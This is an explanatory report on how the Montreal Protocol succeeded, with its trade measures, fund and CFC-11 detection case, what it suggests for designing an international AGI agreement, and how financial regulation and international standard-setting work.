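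After the phase-out date, a government could ask for an essential-use exemption if a use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example for CFCs. These exemptions let members ban CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators without first finding an alternative for every use. A few uses remain hard to replace. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), members were still discussing halon 1301, a fire suppressant used in aircraft, in July 2026.

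### Bringing in the rest of the world

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. Developing countries also had less to gain because, as Sunstein notes, the extra skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatened light-skinned people.

The protocol gave developing countries more time. Those that used little of the controlled chemicals per person could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to start cutting. India and China stayed out anyway. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

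The fund is still the main subject of bargaining. Members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The package covers little more than half of the panel's lower estimate, though the secretariat calls it adequate.

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from buying controlled chemicals from non-members or selling to them. The ban also covered some products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the Protocol's limits.

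Members that miss their targets usually receive help with conditions attached. A committee of ten countries reviews members' reported data, and a government that expects to miss its targets can report itself. The committee then recommends a plan with deadlines, often supported by outside money. Members can also issue a warning or, as a last resort, suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

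Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members limited its exports, donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. The procedure is now routine. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members adopted nine decisions under it at a single meeting in November 2025.

### What the United States stood to gain

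Sunstein's explanation for the treaty's success begins with American self-interest. He reproduces an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Everyone follows the protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

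Most of the benefit came from lives saved. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled the chemicals. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, and such distant benefits count for little unless analysts discount the future at a low rate. Sunstein also acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look good. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, though, the United States would still have gained more than six times the cost by acting alone.

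Forecasts of ozone loss show why Washington wanted a treaty as well as its own cuts. Without controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If only the United States acted, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%. With the protocol, they would be 1.9% and 1.2%. American cuts alone would slow the loss at first, but growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would eventually offset almost all of the benefit.

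The Reagan administration was divided over strong controls, which the EPA wanted and the White House budget office did not. According to Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of the controls, even on industry's figures. Sunstein builds on a 1997 Canadian study to estimate global costs of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060 and global net benefits of around $900 billion.

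### DuPont's change of position

The costs looked low partly because industry had stopped saying they would be ruinous. After Molina and Rowland's paper, a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that their hypothesis was "purely speculative". Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half without waiting for proof. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

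In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze, although it still denied any imminent danger. It and other producers later pledged to stop making CFCs altogether. Sunstein considers their reasons unclear. The discovery of the ozone hole had made CFCs bad for a company's reputation, and they were not very profitable. American firms had also made progress on substitutes, which some Europeans suspected them of having developed in secret.

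Substitutes that cost more than CFCs would sell badly while CFCs remained legal, so a ban would create a market for whichever company had the best replacement. DuPont also warned that the agreement had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries that had not signed. Both points are consistent with DuPont expecting to profit from the change. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, which had encouraged its government to resist controls, saw the same opportunity by 1990.

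### Barrett's argument about trade

Nearly every other country also joined, which American self-interest does not explain. Most governments would prefer to let others cut emissions, because a country that cuts its own pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that the trade restrictions gave governments a reason to join instead of leaving the cuts to others.

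For example, suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 3 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country therefore loses 2 by cutting, whatever the others do. So no country cuts, even though each would be better off by 7 if all ten did.

Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 0.5, and that members of the treaty trade only with other members. A country is deciding whether to join when *k* of the other nine are already inside:

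- Cutting emissions changes its position by 1 − 3 = −2.
- It gains trade with the *k* members, worth 0.5*k*.
- It loses trade with the 9 − *k* countries still outside, worth 0.5(9 − *k*).

The total is −2 + 0.5*k* − 0.5(9 − *k*), which simplifies to *k* − 6.5.

| Other countries already inside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.5 |
| 9 | +2.5 |

A country does better by staying out until seven others have joined. After that, it does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each new member, so all ten countries join. None then wants to leave, and the members never have to carry out their threat.

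But the example is also stable when nobody joins. Even a group of seven would dissolve, because each member has only six partners and would gain 0.5 by leaving. A treaty therefore needs a way to get past the threshold. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This let a government join without the risk of belonging to a small group that had cut itself off from its main trading partners.

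Real countries were not identical, which made cooperation easier. The United States wanted to cut CFCs regardless of what other countries did, so the treaty covered a large market from the start.

The threat also has to be believable, even though a trade ban hurts the members that impose it. Barrett thinks it was believable for CFCs because members had their own reason to restrict trade, which was to stop production from moving to outsiders, who would have taken the members' business and undone their cuts.

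### The CFC-11 emissions

The system depends heavily on governments' own reports, which did not reveal a serious violation after 2012. Members were supposed to have ended nearly all production of CFC-11, once common in foam insulation, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the increase.

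Stations in remote places can measure global emissions but do little to locate their source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) therefore used instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to the mainland to detect pollution from particular regions. They combined the spikes in CFC-11 with computer models of the winds to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, partly because few stations cover other parts of the world in such detail.

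The most likely cause was new, illegal production of CFC-11 for foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using it. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Emissions fell significantly after 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

Catching the unexpected CFC-11 production early limited the damage. The modelling study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production would delay the ozone hole's recovery by a few years. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year, roughly the global total from all sources at the time, would have delayed it by well over a decade.

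The case is encouraging about detection, but it relied on two stations being in the right place. At their November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on how to run new stations in regions that have few. They also discussed a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, but only encouraged countries to share their measurements.

Legal emissions may now be a bigger problem than illegal ones. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as ingredients, or "feedstocks", for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical leakage at 3.6% and found that feedstock use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If this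 continues, they expect chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. (Ozone there should recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy it.)

Between the 2006 and 2022 assessments, the forecast date for chlorine and bromine had already slipped from 2049 to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the delay to changes in the models as well as emissions. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) urged governments to close the treaty's gaps, but talks on feedstocks in November 2025 ended without agreement.

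### Disputed explanations

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's account of the role that cost-benefit analysis played. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubts that the method is reliable and thinks the comparison with climate change plays down important differences between the two problems. Sunstein's own history gives the doubters some support. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action before the economists' study settled the argument inside the administration, and public fear of skin cancer did not depend on cost-benefit analysis. The study may have mattered mainly because it took away the opponents' best argument. Sunstein's broader claim would still hold, since Americans could see that they had a lot to gain and little to lose.

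The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge. Barrett argues that countries needed an incentive because each would otherwise have left the work to others. Sunstein replies that the United States and several other important countries had no reason to cheat, and he cites research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showing that many countries cut their CFC emissions earlier and by more than the protocol required. However, those governments may have cut early because they expected the treaty. A fully effective trade threat never has to be carried out, so the record would look much the same if the threat had been unnecessary.

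The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different countries. Self-interest explains the United States well but India and China poorly, since they joined only after states had agreed to the fund. But by then India and China also faced losing trade with most of the world's CFC users, so we cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the trade threat.

Whether governments could agree because industry already had substitutes is also disputed. In 1987 companies had proven substitutes for only some uses, and Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives much of the credit for later progress to the technology panel. With a deadline coming, engineers from competing firms had a reason to pool what they knew, and they often found that they could manage without CFCs sooner than anyone had predicted. For instance, many electronics makers that had cleaned circuit boards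 with a CFC switched to soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary.

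## Could an agreement on AGI be built like the Montreal Protocol?

Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In the popular version, the whole world met in Montreal that year and agreed to save the ozone layer. The introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode about lessons for AI with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, tells a similar story. The remaining countries joined over the next two decades, as members tightened the limits, restricted trade with outsiders and set up a fund. People designing an AGI agreement can copy these measures, and several have tried, but they have no equivalent of the cheap replacements for CFCs that made the measures much easier to accept.

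### Limits that members can revise

The Montreal Protocol sets numerical limits and specifies in advance who may change them. A 1995 adjustment, reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight". This reduced each industrial country's allowance of HCFCs, a less harmful stopgap for CFCs.

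Members must receive a proposal at least six months before they vote on it, and a decision normally takes effect six months after they are notified of it, so a change usually takes at least a year. That is short compared with the decades that the chemicals stay in the air, but it could be too long for a compute limit. Suppose the threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency from the earlier inspection example came every year. If each revision took a year and was based only on conditions when it was proposed, the new limit would be about three times too loose when it took effect.

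The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a faster procedure for changing its limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. About 290 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier for inspections. The head of a new international agency could change the limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. The council would decide by majority vote if its members could not reach consensus within 24 hours.

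The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to tighten the limit against the wishes of both the United States and China. Countries outvoted under the Montreal Protocol had to give up a chemical somewhat sooner than they wanted. Losing a vote on compute would give a country a much stronger reason to ignore the result, because it might lose its lead in a technology it considered decisive.

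A schedule agreed in advance might be easier to accept. The limit could fall by a set fraction each year unless the council voted to hold it, and members could base the fraction on estimates of algorithmic progress. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that regulators could make such estimates without seeing the algorithms, using how much compute developers used and how well their models performed.

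Even a limit that keeps up with average progress could fail if someone found a new way to build AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) argues that limits on training, chips and research would hold superintelligence back if governments adopted them now, but concedes that new development methods could weaken those limits.

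An AI agreement would also need a way to loosen its limits if safety research made larger systems acceptable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising a compute limit. If members could not agree on these in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives a lot of power to a government that wants to race, since it could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

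### A framework first, limits later

The Vienna Convention committed states to cooperate on ozone before they had agreed on any limits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a similar sequence for AI. States would first adopt a convention containing little more than an objective, some principles and a regular conference of its members. They would then negotiate separate protocols, for which the paper suggests nine topics, ranging from access to AI tools to military use.

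The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist |

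A council would set the level of risk for each tier, and a scientific commission would assess the systems. A type of AI could therefore move between tiers as the evidence changed, without a new treaty.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the conventions on climate change and organised crime as examples of framework treaties, rather than the one on ozone. The climate convention shows how slowly protocols can follow. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, note that the Montreal Protocol took effect four months after the Vienna Convention. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, in which case they will probably face the same deadlock when they negotiate the protocols.

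Supporters of CFC controls were preparing for a protocol before the Vienna Convention was finished. According to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), people from six countries, known as the Toronto Group, proposed accompanying the convention with a resolution that called for protocol negotiations. Villalobos and Maas would create similar pressure by listing the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. They would also put firm obligations in the first treaty wherever states already agree.

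Finke would go further and impose limits immediately, leaving only the conditions for relaxing them until later. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to do research first, whereas AI is advancing quickly and exponentially. Finke's approach is safer if governments will accept it, but the Vienna Convention was easy to sign because it left binding limits until later.

### Experts and evidence

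The ozone panels could not set limits either. They presented options, and governments chose among them. The panels were influential because the treaty gave them a place in its timetable. Under the rule quoted by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, members must reassess the controls at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year beforehand. In the first round, a working group of members combined the panels' findings and drew up recommendations on the limits. A technical committee also reviews requests to keep using methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, and recommends which ones members should grant.

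AI has at least two international expert bodies. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. It reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes assessments meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel reports to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

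Neither body's findings oblige governments to vote on a limit, since no international limit exists. The same reports could matter much more under a treaty that made governments respond by a fixed date. Giving experts the final say would be harder. Finke considers requiring members to get approval from a council of experts before raising a compute limit, but expects governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty. Governments might be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about losing control of AI. CIGI's version, in which scientists advise and a political council decides, is closer to the ozone arrangement.

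The ozone panels could also share what they knew more freely, because explaining how to clean circuit boards without CFCs helped everyone to comply. Explaining how to train a model with less compute might help everyone to evade a limit on compute. Trager and colleagues worry that a standards body, which would work best if it understood the leading methods, could then help to spread them.

AI also has no equivalent of the ozone column, the total amount of ozone above a given place. Instruments can measure it from the ground or from space, and British scientists in Antarctica found that it was falling sharply each spring. Governments could track this measurement when they acted, although some of the science was unsettled. According to IDOS's *World Ozone Day*, the effects of ultraviolet radiation on people were still uncertain in the 1980s, as was the link between some of the chemicals and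 ozone loss.

Counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute for a measurement like that of the ozone layer. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Such a count depends on how many people use AI and what they report, and a low count would be weak evidence about more capable systems. Safety test results, unlike ozone measurements, depend on how hard the testers try. Finke describes a model whose safeguards testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total. None of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days after the developer opened the challenge to the public.

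### Trade restrictions and certification

Trager and colleagues propose using access to markets to give countries a reason to join. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies, if they had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would not buy goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

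National regulators would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute (the paper's example is 10^24 operations), the companies that trained them, and data centres with more than roughly 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so the plan also covers cloud services. The international body would inspect regulators rather than laboratories, so governments would have less reason to fear that it would leak commercial or military secrets.

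The plan can also make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that stopped restricting trade with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. Without such a condition, governments usually leave the punishment of outsiders to others, because it loses them money and goodwill. However, Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left the agreement, others might follow until little of it remained.

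Their best precedent is aviation, where governments follow international standards partly to get access to American airports. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties on trade and finance mostly worked while most others did not. The review is weaker support than it seems, because a treaty about trade is different from a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached.

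The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but nobody can tell by examining a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a milder version of this problem when they considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. They decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible.

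Chips and cloud services are more promising because they come from fewer suppliers and buyers need a steady supply. Losing access to them would badly hurt most countries. But the threat is weakest against the countries most likely to build AGI, because American companies design most of the leading chips and China is developing its own.

Members would also have trouble detecting some kinds of cheating. Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China because instruments downwind picked up the gas. Copying a model's weights releases nothing that such instruments could measure, so members would probably miss the spread of an existing model, though they might detect a large training run.

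### What a fund could pay for

The Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of switching, had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group. The arrangement works partly because engineers can estimate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory.

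An AI fund could pay for similar things in poorer countries, such as training regulators, keeping records of chips and securing data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body they propose could monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it themselves. These costs would be fairly small and easy to calculate.

The United States and China would give up the most under an AGI agreement, and nobody can calculate what they would lose by not building AGI. It would also be odd to ask poorer countries to compensate them. Investors in frontier developers would probably want compensation too. DuPont did not need any, because it could sell replacements for CFCs.

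### Whether narrow AI could replace AGI

When Tom Dlal celebrated the protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated and substitution was easy. Another pointed out that frontier AI is concentrated too. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances, and frontier developers are probably no more numerous. But the objection was also about substitution. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or clean circuit boards and did not care which chemical did the job. An AGI agreement needs something that developers can sell, and governments can use, instead of AGI.

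Several researchers think such a substitute for AGI is possible. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised services could together provide what people want from AGI, including the development of new services, without a single system that pursues its own long-term goals. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists enormously even though it cannot plan.

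In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a broadly capable "Scientist AI" without agency, meaning that it would not pursue goals through action. It would form theories about the world and estimate the probability of answers to questions. For example, it might judge how likely a drug is to work, and people would decide whether to test it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes restricting AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

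The standard reply is that these systems lack what makes AGI worth building. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that customers will prefer a system that does the job to one that only gives advice, and that an agent can also become more intelligent because it can choose what to look up, try and compute. Generality also saves money, since an employer does not have to find and connect a separate tool for each task. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so both generality and autonomy are part of what the company set out to build.

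Some of the proposed substitutes for AGI could also be turned into AGI. A short program can query a question-answering system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat the process. Drexler's services could become something very like AGI if somebody connected enough of them. A treaty would have to restrict these combinations too. The Montreal Protocol didn't face this problem, because the owner of a new refrigerator could not use it to make CFCs.

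Narrow systems could probably substitute for AGI in many well-defined tasks, such as driving or reading medical scans. They are less convincing substitutes in open-ended work such as running a company, planning a war or doing AI research. Such work may be a minority of AGI's uses, but it is a large part of why companies and governments are racing to build it.

Advocates of substitutes can cite DuPont. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the company argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after countries signed the protocol. AI developers may similarly be neglecting safer kinds of AI because riskier kinds are legal and sell better. But DuPont sold many other products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on general models and would have much more to lose.

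MIRI's draft leaves some room for substitutes. Its executive council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the agency's head considered safe. These exemptions would need careful checks because a substitute can bring a new danger, as HFCs did. For example, a narrow system for designing proteins could help someone design a toxin.

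### When the tipping point disappears

The earlier example of ten countries shows why substitutes matter so much. A country's net benefit from joining was *k* − 6.5, where *k* was the number of other countries that were members, so a country gained by joining once seven others had joined.

A country that stayed out of that agreement only avoided the cost of cutting its emissions, but a country that stays out of an AGI agreement might also gain a lot by building AGI. Let *g* be the extra value of building AGI compared with using the best AI the agreement allows. A country gives up *g* when it joins, so joining is now worth *k* − 6.5 − *g*.

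| Private gain from staying out (*g*) | Value of joining when all nine others are members | Other members needed before joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | 7 |
| 1 | +1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | Joining never pays |
| 10 | −7.5 | Joining never pays |

The tipping point disappears when *g* exceeds 2.5, because a country then does better outside even if every other country has joined. Better substitutes, which lower *g*, can bring the tipping point back, and so can harsher trade restrictions. If trade with each partner is worth *t* instead of 0.5, full membership is stable if 9*t* − 2 exceeds *g*, where 2 is a country's net cost of cutting emissions. With a private gain of 10, trade with each partner would have to be worth more than 1.33, over two and a half times its value in the original example.

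The gain from building AGI may also grow as more countries join the agreement, because a country that builds it while its rivals hold back has no competition. Suppose staying out brings a gain of *h* for every country that has joined, instead of a fixed *g*. Joining is then worth *k* − 6.5 − *hk*. If *h* is above about 0.28, the last country refuses to join even when the other nine have joined. If *h* is above 1, each new member makes the next country less willing to join, which is the opposite of what happened with CFCs.

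Most countries can't build AGI, so their private gain from staying out of an agreement is close to zero. In the original example, the agreement could survive without two of the ten countries, because each of the eight members would have seven partners and would still gain 0.5 by staying. It would collapse if a third country stayed out. Eight members would be a great success for ozone, since they would prevent 80% of the emissions. But the two holdouts on AGI might be the United States and China, and the agreement would then bind only countries that couldn't have built AGI anyway.

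The numbers are invented, and governments don't know the real value of *g*. It could be negative if an AGI that nobody could control would harm the country that built it. Each government would then have its own reason to stop, as the United States had with CFCs, and the agreement would depend much less on trade restrictions. But a government that expects to control its AGI will estimate that *g* is far above zero.

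## What does financial regulation do, and how well has it worked?

Financial regulators let private firms take risks for profit and try to keep the losses from spreading to everyone else. They rarely ban anything. Most of their powers come from national law, and governments coordinate the rules across borders with hardly any treaties. The 2008 financial crisis led governments to rewrite many of those rules, and the bank runs of 2023 tested the new ones.

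### From the licence to the winding-up plan

A company needs a licence to take deposits from the public. The licensing authority examines the company's owners, managers, business plan and starting funds, and can later withdraw the licence or close the bank.

Once a bank is open, the central rule concerns its capital. A bank pays for its loans and securities partly with debts, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called equity. Losses reduce the equity first, and the bank fails when its debts exceed its assets. Here are two banks that each have assets of 100:

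| | Equity of 4 | Equity of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 96 | 90 |
| Equity after a loss of 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Equity after a loss of 5 | −1 (the bank fails) | 5 |
| Owners' yearly return if assets earn 5% and debts cost 4% | 29% | 14% |

The last row shows why owners may prefer the fragile bank. They earn twice the return in a good year, and in a bad year they lose at most the 4 they put in, while depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear any further loss. Without a legal minimum, a bank therefore has good reason to hold less capital than the public would like.

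Regulators set actual capital requirements as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A safe government bond may count for nothing in this total, while an ordinary business loan counts in full. Before 2008 the international minimum was 8%, but only 2 percentage points of that had to be common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses most reliably. The post-crisis standards, known as Basel III, raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%.

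A bank can also run out of cash while its assets still exceed its debts, because depositors can withdraw money faster than the bank can raise it by selling loans. Basel III therefore requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

Prudential supervision, the continuing oversight of a firm's soundness, goes beyond checking these ratios. Examiners have a legal right to read a bank's internal records and question its managers. They grade the bank, identify problems it must fix, and can restrict its business if it doesn't.

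In a stress test, the supervisor estimates whether each bank would have enough capital left after a severe recession. The largest American banks passed in June 2026, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. But a test covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), assumed very low interest rates in its main scenario for 2022, and rising rates helped cause the bank failures of the following year.

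In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders may now find mistakes in the models, but banks may also find it easier to arrange their holdings to suit the test.

Large banks must also prepare for their own failure, because ordinary bankruptcy is too slow when millions of customers need their money the next morning. The international standard for winding up such banks, the Key Attributes, dates from October 2011, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. One of its tools is the bail-in, in which the authorities turn some of a bank's bonds into shares. Suppose 6 of the fragile bank's 96 in debts are such bonds. After a loss of 5, its assets are 95, which is 1 less than its debts. Converting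 the bonds cuts its debts to 90, which gives it equity of 5 without any public money.

Identity checks are meant instead to keep criminals from using the bank. Staff verify who a customer is, look for the real owner behind a company, watch for unusual payments and report suspicions to the authorities. They must ask riskier customers more questions, such as where their money came from.

### How sound banks can make an unsound system

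Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100 and equity of 6, and each holds 50 in the same kind of mortgage security. Each could absorb a loss of 5 on its other loans, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time might pass them all. Then one bank needs cash quickly and sells its securities, which pushes their price down by 10%. The other nine each lose 5 and have equity of 1 left. The prudent response for each is to sell some securities too, but if their sales push the price down by just another 3%, all nine will be bankrupt.

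The 2008 crisis spread through links like these. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, a large money market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and people rushed to withdraw from similar funds. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities for banks around the world. When it couldn't pay, the US government rescued it.

Credit rating agencies had led many firms to make the same mistake about mortgage securities. The companies that created these securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a competitor. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models relied on years in which house prices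 had mostly risen, but the agencies had little commercial reason to look for the error.

Regulators made the damage worse by relying on the ratings. Under American rules at the time, a bank with $100 in ordinary home mortgages needed about $4 of capital. If it instead held top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.60. Generous ratings therefore let banks hold less capital against the same kind of risk, in addition to misleading investors. Congress later told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

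Governments responded to the crisis with macroprudential regulation, rules aimed at risks that build up across the financial system. One rule lets authorities raise capital requirements in a boom and lower them in a downturn, so that banks don't all have to cut lending at once. Another requires extra capital from systemically important banks, whose failure could disable much of the system. The international surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on a bank's size, its complexity, its links to other firms and how hard it would be to replace. This gives banks some reason to become smaller and simpler.

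A bank can also look smaller by cutting back certain activities just before the supervisor measures them. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would measure some indicators as an average over the year instead of at year-end. They would also set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that a bank would gain less from staying just below a threshold.

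### Standards without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes the international standards on bank capital. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. After a government writes the standards into its own rules, the committee publishes an assessment of how closely those rules match the standards. In 2014 it rated the European Union "materially non-compliant". The EU still kept some of its departures from the standards, including lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses.

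The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which adopted the Key Attributes, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies. It also cannot compel its members, but they agree to peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine how well a member has kept its promises and publish their findings. A 2024 review of Switzerland, for example, recommended more resources and stronger powers for its supervisor.

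Governments have several reasons to comply besides not wanting their own banks to fail. A country that raises capital requirements alone may worry that its banks will lose business to less careful foreign ones, and a common minimum reduces that worry. Complying can also help a country's banks enter foreign markets. Since 1991, American law has generally required regulators to check that a foreign bank has comprehensive supervision at home before they let it open a branch. Investors also compare banks' capital ratios, and a bank that falls short may have to pay more to borrow. This pressure is strongest on countries whose banks want to do business abroad.

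The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses public embarrassment more. Three times a year, it updates two lists of countries with deficient controls. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates under closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 of them in June, including Kuwait, Vietnam and Monaco.

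The other list is a call for action against high-risk countries. After the October 2026 meeting, it still included only Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to require extra checks on business with Burma.

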